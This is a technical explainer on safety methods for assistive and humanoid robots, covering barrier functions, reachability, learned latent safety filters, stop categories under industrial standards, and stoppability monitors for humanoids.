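$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the policy proposes moving towards the face at 0.10 m/s and sideways at 0.03 m/s from 4 cm away, the filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.04 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this kind of optimisation to run in real time and applied it mainly to cars.

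The guarantee holds only if the distance is correct and the arm can move as the formula requires. If the user's head moves forward at 10 cm/s while the spoon is 4 cm away, the spoon must retreat at 6 cm/s. If the head moves at 50 cm/s, the required speed rises to 46 cm/s, which the motors may not reach in time.

Braking is also limited. An arm that follows the speed limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of $2v$, so an arm that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² must never go faster than 0.25 m/s. The simple rule allows higher speeds at distances beyond 14.5 cm, so the designers would have to add a separate speed cap.

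A filter can also leave the robot stuck, a problem described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). If a glass stands directly between the spoon and the mouth, the policy may keep commanding a forward movement while the filter keeps cancelling it, so the robot avoids knocking over the glass but doesn't feed the user.

### When the spoon has to touch the user

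A spoon that always stays 2 cm away can feed only people who can lean forward. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that places food inside the mouths of people who cannot, including people with quadriplegia. To do this, the robot has to switch from a distance limit to a force limit at the right moment.

A barrier function can limit force as well as distance, and *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) addresses this use. With a maximum force $F_{\max}$ and a measured force $F$, the function becomes $h = F_{\max} - F$. Suppose the maximum is 3 N and each further millimetre of pressing adds 0.5 N. At the same rate of 2 per second, a spoon pressing with 1 N may advance at up to 8 mm/s, and one pressing with 2.5 N at up to 2 mm/s. Teeth are far stiffer than this, so the force would rise much faster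 against them. A flexible spoon or arm slows the rise, which gives the filter more time to respond.

The system must also decide when to change the rule. If it does so too late, the spoon is stuck in front of an open mouth, and if it does so too early or in the wrong place, the filter allows the spoon to press against a cheek with up to 3 N. The system should therefore change the rule only when it has a recent estimate of where the mouth is, there is a sign that the user is ready, and the spoon is already moving slowly.

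Existing systems show that this decision is hard to automate. The 2019 robot stores the mouth position after the first successful spoonful and reuses it to save time, with a button for estimating it again. A filter that relied only on the stored position could allow contact in the wrong place if the user had since slumped in the chair. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) paused after scanning the food and after detecting the face, and moved towards the participant only once a researcher had confirmed. It also aborted automatically if the force exceeded 3 N. All 11 participants were able-bodied, so the study provides little evidence about people who cannot pull away.

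Switching back to the 2 cm rule requires just as much care. If the robot does so while the spoon is still at the lips, then $d = 0$ and the formula requires the spoon to retreat at 4 cm/s or more. That is reasonable if the mouth is open, but not if the user has just bitten down on the spoon.

### Computing the point of no return

A barrier function works only if someone can find a suitable $h$. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes which states are hopeless. It gives each state $s$ a value, the worst safety margin that the robot will meet from there if it does everything possible to avoid failure:

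$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the current safety margin, $a$ is an action and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. The formula takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value the robot can still reach. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable.

In the earlier braking example, a spoon moving at 20 cm/s needed 6 cm to stop. If its present margin to the line it must not cross is 3 cm, its value is −3 cm, because it cannot stop until it is 3 cm past the line. At 10 cm/s from the same position, it needs only 2 cm to stop, so its value is 1 cm and the filter can let it continue.

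*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also covers disturbances, by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who always chooses the worst possible disturbance. In feeding, that disturbance would be the user's head moving towards the spoon as fast as the designers consider possible. A state is safe only if the arm can avoid failure even then.

The exact method divides each quantity that describes the system into steps and computes a value for every combination, so the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) made this fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving, but only for up to four quantities. With 31 steps for each of four quantities, there are about 920,000 combinations, and the computation takes 16 milliseconds on one graphics card. With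 51 steps, it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates of a 30 Hz controller.

Describing the state of an arm with seven joints takes at least 14 numbers, the angle and speed of each joint. Even the coarser grid would then have more than $10^{20}$ combinations, and including the user's head or the soup would add more.

### Treating a spill as a failure

The exact method also needs equations for how everything moves, and nobody has practical equations for soup in a tilting bowl. Nakamura and colleagues' solution is the latent safety filter, which does the calculation inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot's sensors will show after a given action. They build it in four steps:

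1. An encoder learns to compress camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state.
2. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the present one and an action.
3. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, such as spilled food.
4. A reinforcement learning program tries out actions in the world model. It learns an approximation of $V$ and a fallback policy that keeps $V$ as high as possible.

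During use, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where they could also calculate the exact answer. Starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable, the fallback avoided it in 240, using only images and the car's heading. A similar filter that received the car's exact position avoided it in 246. In the task with the red and green blocks, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter, compared with 36% without it, and the share of successful runs rose from 64% to 80%.

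The next test used a real arm to pick up an open bag of sweets. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 successful grasps and 150 spills. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A good policy lost one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The filter therefore reduced the poor policy's spills without hindering the good one.

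These results are encouraging for preventing a bowl of soup from tipping. However, the filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict, so the training data must include examples of such failures. As with failure monitors, collecting them is practical for spilled soup but not for injuries.

The filter also depends on objects behaving as they did in training. It still worked when the bag had a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of two other sweets, which were stiffer. Thick soup and thin broth could differ in a similar way.

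### When the world model is wrong

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They used a world model to predict what would happen if a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the model's training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

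Their extension, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which conformal calibration sets from familiar runs, the filter treats the predicted state as if it were a spill. They tested this in 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

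| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures of the three, but it overrode the policy in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary latent filter. It also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga.

Disagreement is not a reliable sign of error, because all the networks can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed, and the car crashed. In a more complex task with a simulated arm, UNISafe instead classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

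Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent errors are large, the filter considers a wider set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible next states and uses the lowest value among them:

$$\bar V = \min_{z \in \mathcal{U}} V(z)$$

The test consisted of 480 runs in which a real arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but fast enough for an arm controlled at 15 Hz. However, it becomes cautious only after a prediction has been wrong, which may be too late for a sudden movement near someone's face.

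### Changing the constraint during use

What counts as a failure can change from one meal to the next. For example, a caregiver may want the robot to keep food away from a new dressing on the user's arm. An ordinary latent filter would need retraining to do this. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by letting a person specify the failure with a picture. The filter is trained by treating random images from its data as failures to avoid. During use, it measures how similar the predicted state is to the picture and intervenes before they become too similar.

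In tests, an arm swept chocolates across a table, and AnySafe used pictures of chocolates in forbidden areas as its constraints. It kept to these constraints more reliably than three fixed filters, each trained for one area. It also recognised a forbidden area between two of the trained ones, which all three fixed filters missed. A setting controls how far the robot stays from the forbidden area.

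The filter's accuracy depends on how it measures similarity, though. In simulation, when it used the world model's own measure, it wrongly classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. An extra network trained on labelled distances reduced this to 8%. AnySafe also works only for constraints that resemble images from its training, so it might not work with a picture of a new dressing.

### Refusing movements that are safe

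A filter can be too cautious because its encoder has discarded important information. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, the filter has to block the movement in both to avoid the danger.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They sorted recorded movements into groups with similar latent states and actions, then calculated the share of safe movements that were in a group with at least one dangerous movement, which they call the overlap. If a group contains nine safe movements and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group can refuse the dangerous movement only by also refusing the nine safe ones. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe movements that such a filter can refuse while accepting no dangerous ones.

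Their test was a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a block that appears in a different place each time. They compared three encoders. For each, they trained a filter that could also make different decisions within a group, and calibrated it to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
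|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's own encoder had discarded it. A filter using that encoder could not distinguish any of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. With a separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%.

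This result comes from only one simulated maze, but it could plausibly apply to feeding. An encoder trained to predict images may discard the faint steam over a bowl, because steam has little effect on what the cameras show next. A separate safety encoder could learn to retain information about the steam. But if the camera images contain no sign of the food's temperature, no encoder can recover it from them, and the robot needs a thermometer.

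### What refusal costs the user

An assistive robot that leaves a task unfinished can harm the person who depends on it. An unfinished meal leaves them hungry, and an unfinished transfer could leave them sitting on the edge of a bed. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less harmful than a failure, because a failure is irreversible and an unfinished task leaves everything intact. That is true of a vase on a shelf, but less true for a person who needs the robot's help. None of the latent filter experiments involved assisting a person, so they provide no estimate of the harm from unfinished tasks.

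Small refusal rates can also add up. At 15 checks a second, a spoonful that takes 20 seconds involves 300 checks. If the filter wrongly refused 1% of safe movements, and the refusals were independent, 95% of spoonfuls would include at least one wrong refusal. In practice, refusals tend to cluster, so the share would be lower.

If the filter only slows the spoon for a moment, the user may not notice. But Cao and Bansal found that some runs stayed unfinished because the policy had not learned how to continue after an intervention. Training the policy on such interruptions seems better than loosening the filter, because it helps the user without allowing more dangerous movements.

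The threshold should also depend on where the spoon is, as with a failure monitor. When the spoon is in the user's mouth, refusing a movement could stop the robot from taking it out, so the check should be much less restrictive for a slow withdrawal along a known path.

### Which guarantees survive

The proofs for barrier functions and exact reachability assume a correct model of how the system moves. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of $V$ can all be wrong. The guarantees for UNISafe and for Cao and Bansal's filter do not limit how often the robot will cause harm. UNISafe's guarantee limits only how often it flags familiar predictions as unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's limits how often prediction errors exceed the range that their filter considers.

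Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, worked out when a guarantee about latent states also holds for the real world. If the filter keeps a barrier function of the latent state within its limit, then under certain conditions the true safety margin $h$ satisfies

$$h \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right)$$

The first term allows for errors in the world model. $\gamma$ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how the latent state moves, $L$ is how steeply the barrier function changes, and $\alpha$ is the barrier function's rate. The second term, $\bar D$, allows for what the encoder discards. It is the most that true safety can fall below a reference level among states the filter cannot distinguish. To get a useful guarantee, designers have to make the filter stricter by both amounts and then check that the robot can still satisfy it.

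$\bar D$ stays small if the discarded quantity settles by itself. Soup sloshing in a spoon, for example, soon comes to rest, so a fixed margin can cover it. But no guarantee is possible if the quantity can grow without limit, makes the situation increasingly dangerous and leaves no trace in the latent state.

Unswallowed food comes close to this second case. If the encoder does not capture how much food is still in the user's mouth, the robot could keep offering spoonfuls while the risk of choking rises. The amount has an upper limit, so a guarantee is possible in principle, but the filter would have to assume that the mouth is always full and block every spoonful.

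Cao and Bansal's method would not solve this problem. The world model can perfectly predict everything it represents while the quantity it leaves out becomes dangerous, so there is no prediction error to detect. The only remedy is to change what information the encoder keeps or add a sensor.

The guarantee from conformal calibration holds for any encoder, however poor. In the maze, it limited the average share of dangerous actions that a filter accepted to 2%. The filter with the world model's own encoder met this target overall but accepted 15% of the dangers that came from the block, so the average can hide a serious weakness. The guarantee also requires the dangers in use to resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions and not from the planner.

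Finally, the guarantee depends on the robot having a safe action available whenever the filter blocks a movement. In the maze, the ball braked, and it touched nothing afterwards in any of the 2,500 runs checked. A feeding arm cannot always rely on braking.

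## Stopping and the safe state

Supervisors, failure monitors, plan checks and safety filters all stop the robot when no better response is available. This works only if the robot can stop in time and is safe once it has stopped. A feeding arm fixed beside a table usually meets both conditions while the spoon is over the bowl, but a two-legged robot carrying a pan across the kitchen may meet neither.

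### Five kinds of stop

People use the word "stop" for at least five different events:

| | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The robot's ordinary software or a request from the user | The arm waits over the bowl while the user talks |
| Normal stop | Someone ends the work | After the meal, the arm puts the spoon down and folds up |
| Protective stop | The safety system, automatically | The arm halts because the contact force has passed its limit |
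| Emergency stop | A person, through a dedicated device | The caregiver presses the red button because the arm is about to knock over the soup |
| Shutdown | Someone switches the robot off | The caregiver turns off the arm for the night |

A pause and a protective stop can look the same to someone watching, but a pause depends on the robot's ordinary software and may not work if that software has crashed. A pause therefore does not count as protection. A protective stop needs its own reliable route to the motors.

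An emergency stop is also a poor substitute for a normal one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires a normal stop that ends work safely, for instance without accidentally releasing a load. The requirement is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop were the easiest way to end a meal with a feeding robot, people would press it every day, sometimes while the robot was holding a full spoon.

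The same standard sets a higher default reliability for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. This makes sense because the protective stop has to work when nobody is paying attention, while the emergency stop only supplements it.

### What happens to the power

Stops also differ in what happens to the motors' power. EN 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

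| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the robot coasts or its mechanical brakes close | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the robot under control | Off once the robot has stopped |
| 2 | The motors slow the robot under control | On |

A category 0 stop opens a switch that cuts power to the motors, so it needs no working software. However, nothing controls the robot's movement as it stops. A category 1 stop can bring a full spoon to rest smoothly before the power goes off, but it depends on the controller until then.

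After a category 2 stop, the arm can hold its position and move again immediately, which is useful if it may need to withdraw the spoon. The arm stays still only as long as its controller works, so designers usually add a separate monitor that cuts the power if the arm starts to drift.

A protective stop may belong to any of the three categories. Machinery standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so it always ends with the power off. This is a problem for robots that need power to stay upright.

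### Why restarting needs a separate act

After a protective or emergency stop, a robot should stay stopped until a person deliberately restarts it. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to a humanoid robot in a test cell at Siemens. The safety controller keeps the stop active until an operator clears the area or releases the emergency button, and then confirms the restart on a screen.

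The rule against automatic restart exists because whatever triggered the stop can disappear while the danger remains. Suppose a caregiver leans in front of the feeding arm to wipe up a spill, and the arm stops. The caregiver then crouches out of the camera's view to pick up a napkin. If the arm restarted automatically, it might swing across as the caregiver stood up. Releasing the emergency button is not a clear signal to restart either, because someone may release it to free a trapped sleeve.

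The scene may also have changed during the stop, for example because the bowl moved. A learned policy may never have been trained to continue from a half-finished movement. A person who restarts the robot has a chance to notice such problems.

When a robot requires a manual restart, a user who cannot operate the controls must wait for someone else. Designers can reduce this problem by using pauses for harmless interruptions and requiring a manual restart only when something may be wrong. For example, the table-top arm that counted hands in its camera image started moving again by itself once the hand was gone. This is convenient, but it is safe only if the system correctly detects whether a hand is present.

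### How far the robot and the person travel

As in the earlier spoon example, a robot that moves at speed $v$, reacts in time $t$ and brakes at a rate $a$ travels $vt + v^2/2a$ before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 2.5 cm before it starts to brake and 3.1 cm while braking, about 5.6 cm in total. At 1 m/s, it travels 10 cm and then 50 cm, or 60 cm in total. Quadrupling the speed makes the braking distance sixteen times as long, which is one reason to keep robots slow near people. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 limits its "reduced speed" function to 250 mm/s, the lower of these two speeds.

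Meanwhile, the person may be moving towards the robot. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s and that a hand reaches at 2 m/s. The robot takes $t + v/a$ seconds to stop, which gives:

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Robot travels | Walking person travels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.35 s | 5.6 cm | 56 cm | 62 cm |
| 1 m/s | 1.1 s | 60 cm | 176 cm | 236 cm |

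In both cases, most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a shorter stopping time is valuable even if the robot itself is slow. Stronger braking would help, but it also makes liquids the robot is carrying tilt more. The surface of soup in a bowl tilts by about 6 degrees during steady braking at 1 m/s². At 4 m/s², it tilts by about 22 degrees, which would spill soup from a full bowl.

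For a fixed protective device such as a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through it, ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance to the hazard as

$$S = KT + C$$

where $K$ is the person's assumed speed and $T$ is the time from detection to standstill. $C$ allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. In millimetres, it is $8(d_o - 14)$, where $d_o$ is the size of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 30 mm would need an extra 128 mm.

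A feeding robot cannot keep this distance from its user, but the calculation still applies to other people in the room.

### The argument for cutting the power

The traditional approach to safe stopping rests on a simple argument:

1. A machine is dangerous because its motors move it.
2. Without power, the motors cannot move it.
3. Once the machine is at rest, it stays at rest and harms nobody.

If all this is true, cutting the power is always safe. The argument is attractive because the resulting safe state needs neither energy nor computation, so a crashed program or an empty battery cannot end it. The parts that cut the power are also simple, and engineers have good data on how often they fail.

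Gravity can still cause harm after a robot loses power. If its gripper opens while holding a pan a metre above the floor, the pan lands 0.45 seconds later at 4.4 m/s. A raised arm can also sink onto whatever is below it.

Designers can solve this for most arms by fitting brakes that engage when the power fails and grippers held shut by a spring. Cutting the power then leaves the arm and the pan where they were.

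A two-legged robot can still fall when brakes lock its joints. The brakes hold its posture, but it stays upright only if its weight is above its feet and it is hardly moving. It tips over if the joints lock in the middle of a step, and it collapses if they go limp instead.

The third-generation Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then connected the robot to a safety controller outside its body. This created a new hazard, because the robot fell if communication with the controller failed, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*.

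Agility later added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that pressing the emergency button now leaves the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling over. Even so, every Digit Agility deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers.

### Where the Siemens stop chain breaks

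Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power. Their August 2026 study tried to identify the exact part of a humanoid's stop that engineers cannot certify.

They used a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, which carried a small cube between two points along a conveyor. The workspace measured about 3 by 1.5 metres and had one open side with a light curtain. They divided the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction:

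1. The light curtain detects a person, or someone presses the emergency button.
2. A safety controller evaluates the signal and decides that the robot must stop.
3. The controller sends a wireless message to a computer on the robot, which tells the walking policy to stop and stand still.

Ding and colleagues built the first two stages from certified components and compared the chain with a standard Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines. In the Siemens design, the reaction is two heavy-duty switches cutting the power. The switches have a calculated dangerous failure rate of $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of operation.

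In the humanoid, an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing policy take the place of those switches. Nobody has established how often either fails dangerously, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for the whole stop. The team had not yet recalculated the rates for the other stages in this cell, but doing so would not provide the two missing rates.

The balancing policy also accounts for most of the delay. Detection, evaluation and the wireless message together normally take up to about 0.1 seconds, while the robot needs 0.3 to 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds.

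That estimate seems to use the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The system tolerates delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and a delay that long brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed, a person covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so the researchers limited its speed and where it could go.

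### Stopping in the middle of a step

Braking harder usually shortens a fixed arm's stop, but braking too hard can push a humanoid past the point where it can recover its balance and cause a fall. Ding and colleagues therefore describe a safe stop as the shortest one that still lets the robot keep its balance.

The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. Designers must therefore use the longer stopping time when they calculate the safe distance.

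Holding still on one leg is not yet a realistic alternative. *First Deployable Dynamic-CoM* tested eight published control policies for humanoids on 90 one-legged motions, and none held a clean one-legged stance in any of them. The robots stayed up only by stepping or hopping. A robot that has to hop to stay up after an emergency stop may move towards the person who pressed the button.

After a successful stop, the robot is still standing and has to keep balancing, so a software fault or a failed sensor could make it fall minutes later. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this kind of stop with a category 1 stop but say the classification needs further checks. As long as the motors stay on, the stop seems closer to category 2, which the standards do not accept for an emergency stop.

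The physical results are encouraging but few. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, such as by switching off the wireless access point, and tested each way three times. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in five. The team left measuring stopping distance to a later study.

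### Safe-stoppability

If a stop can fail, it is important to know from which states it would succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, introduced PRISM, a method that trains a monitor to estimate this and warn when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

PRISM starts from a fixed fallback controller that brings the robot to a minimum-risk condition. For the G1, this is an upright posture with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position beside the body. The safe-stoppability of a state $x$ is the probability that the fallback gets there in time without a failure on the way:

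$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{safe posture reached by } T_{\max},\ \text{no failure before then} \mid x)$$

A state counts as stoppable if the probability that the robot can stop from it without a failure is above a chosen threshold. Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints that move past their limits. The set of stoppable states is a probabilistic version of the set that a supervisor's switch uses, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe.

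Whether a robot can stop safely from a given state depends as much on the fallback manoeuvre as on the robot. One manoeuvre may be unable to stop it safely from a state where another could do so easily.

Testing thousands of emergency stops on a real humanoid would soon destroy it, so PRISM obtains its training examples in simulation:

1. The robot carries out its normal task while the system records its state.
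2. The software puts a simulated robot in one of the recorded states and triggers the fallback.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the safe posture without a failure, the state gets the label 1. Otherwise, it gets 0.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state.

The network can learn probabilities even though each label shows only whether one stop succeeded. If 90 of 100 similar states have the label 1, a prediction of 0.9 minimises the training error.

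Most states are easy to classify. A robot standing upright in open space can stop, for instance, and more examples of this would barely improve the monitor. PRISM therefore trains a first monitor on three recordings of the task and finds where its errors are largest, usually near the boundary between states where the robot can stop and states where it can't. It then takes many samples from those parts of three new recordings and few from the rest, retrains the monitor and repeats the process.

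### What the monitor achieved

The task was to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. Sun and colleagues compared PRISM with monitors that they trained on evenly spaced samples:

| Test | Training method | Recordings | Labelled states | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
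| Simulation | Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | Even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | Even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

In simulation, PRISM was nearly as accurate as even sampling of the same recordings with about 40% fewer labels, which matters because each label requires a complete simulated stop. The benefit on the real robot is less clear. PRISM recognised slightly more unstoppable states than even sampling did, but it also rejected more stoppable ones, and a stricter threshold could have had a similar effect.

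The real-robot test used five new recordings of the G1 at work. The labels for these recordings also came from simulated stops, so the results show how well the monitor predicts the simulated outcome from real states, not how often the physical robot would have fallen.

In Sun and colleagues' evenly spaced samples, about 28% of the simulated states and 35% of those from the real robot were unstoppable, so someone who pressed the button at a random moment would have triggered a failed stop more than a quarter of the time. These data suggest that failed stops are not rare in this task, although the paper describes them as rare in normal operation.

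In simulation, fewer than half of these failures were falls. Typically, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something while moving to the safe posture, because the fallback takes no account of the surroundings. A humanoid leaning over a kitchen counter could have the same problem. In that situation, a fallback that first drew the arms back would probably prevent more harm than a more accurate monitor would.

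When the researchers raised the simulated floor's friction above its usual range, the share of unstoppable states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tipped over them. Homes have smooth tiles, carpets and rubber bath mats, so a monitor for home use would need training on all of them.

Developers can make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. At the strictest setting that Sun and colleagues tested, it recognised 99.4% of unstoppable states, but it also classified 38% of stoppable ones as unstoppable. At that setting, the robot would probably interrupt itself every time it did the task. A middle setting classified about 94% of each kind correctly.

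Accuracy above 99% on simulated states from one task does not show that a monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. Sun and colleagues argue that it does, but this accuracy is not the failure rate of the complete safety function, which also includes sensors, computers and the fallback itself. Ding and colleagues, three of whom were also on the PRISM team, later concluded that such a monitor can reduce the risk but cannot by itself provide the evidence for certification.

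### When a safe stop is no longer possible

A stoppability monitor can trigger a stop before anyone presses a button. If its estimate falls towards the threshold, the robot can stop while it still has a good chance of doing so safely. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected PRISM to the robot's controls in this way, so their tests do not show that it prevents accidents.

It is harder to decide what should happen if someone presses the button when the robot is in an unstoppable state. The robot could try to stop anyway and probably fail, or it could first move to a better state, as Sun and colleagues suggest. But then it would keep moving after being told to stop, and if the person pressed the button because the robot was about to walk into someone, even a half-second delay could be too long.

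*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) proposes a different answer, a system called Safe-Stop that learns a stopping policy and two estimates of whether a stop is feasible. The first estimate comes from the outcomes of actual attempts with that policy, as in PRISM. The second uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states that make failure unavoidable. If both estimates indicate that a stop is feasible, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it switches to a controller that damps its fall by making the joints resist movement.

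| | PRISM | Safe-Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping manoeuvre | Chosen in advance and then fixed | Learned as part of the method |
| Estimate of stoppability | One | Two, which must agree |
| Range of tasks | One known task and environment | Meant to work after any task without retraining |
| If a stop is not feasible | Left to future work | Damped fall |

PRISM and Safe-Stop both use a trained policy as their fallback. The important difference is that Safe-Stop has a response for states in which the robot can no longer stop while staying upright.

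Requiring both estimates to approve a stop makes the robot less likely to attempt a hopeless one, but it can cause unnecessary falls. Suppose each estimate wrongly approves 10% of hopeless stops and wrongly rejects 10% of feasible ones, and the errors are independent. Both would approve only 1% of hopeless stops, but at least one would reject 19% of feasible stops, and the robot would then fall when it could have stayed on its feet. This may be acceptable in an empty laboratory but not beside someone's bed.

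### Falling and kneeling

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot may still be able to influence how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) presents a system, tested on full-scale humanoids, that predicts such falls and switches to a learned protective movement to limit damage to the robot. An assistive robot would need to protect the user first. It might have to fall on its own expensive hands to avoid landing on the user, and training a policy only to protect the hardware would not teach it to do that.

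Agility designed its newest robot, Digit 5, to lower itself before there is an emergency. The robot monitors its surroundings for people and may move away, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

Kneeling is a sensible design because a low robot has less far to fall. If the robot can rest in that position without power, cutting the power becomes safe again. The balance controller, whether learned or programmed, then has to work only for the short time the robot takes to kneel.

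The short time that Digit 5 takes to kneel is still a weakness. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres in each second of that time, so the robot has to detect people early. Digit 5 can also lift about 50 pounds (23 kg), and kneeling with a heavy load may create another hazard. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has partnered with a safety company to provide a pendant for stopping the robot and systems that extend its awareness of its surroundings beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

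Kneeling whenever someone approaches would be much less useful in a home, because people constantly walk past each other in a small kitchen. Agility describes homes as a later step that will require far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety.

### A better stop that is harder to certify

Cutting the power may be the worst way to stop a walking robot, even though it is the easiest stop to certify. Engineers can show that two switches will almost never fail to cut the power, but this does not prove that the person next to the robot will be unhurt.

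Suppose a humanoid in a home has to stop ten times a day while walking. Cutting the power would make it fall nearly every time. A learned stop that failed 1% of the time would cause about one fall every ten days. That rate would still be unacceptable, and nobody could certify the learned stop, but it would be far better than cutting the power.

It is hard to prove that the learned stop is good enough, and testing alone is as demanding as for any learned policy. To show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 stops without a failure, and the result might not hold on a different floor. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to analyse because it does not change, but on a balancing robot its success still depends on the floor, the load and the timing of the step.

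One compromise is to let a learned policy lower the robot into a stable seated position and then have a simple switch cut the power. A certified timer could ensure that the power goes off after, say, three seconds. But the guarantee would cover only the switch and the timer. If the robot were still on its feet after three seconds, cutting the power would make it fall, and leaving the power on would mean relying on a controller that had already failed to seat it in time.

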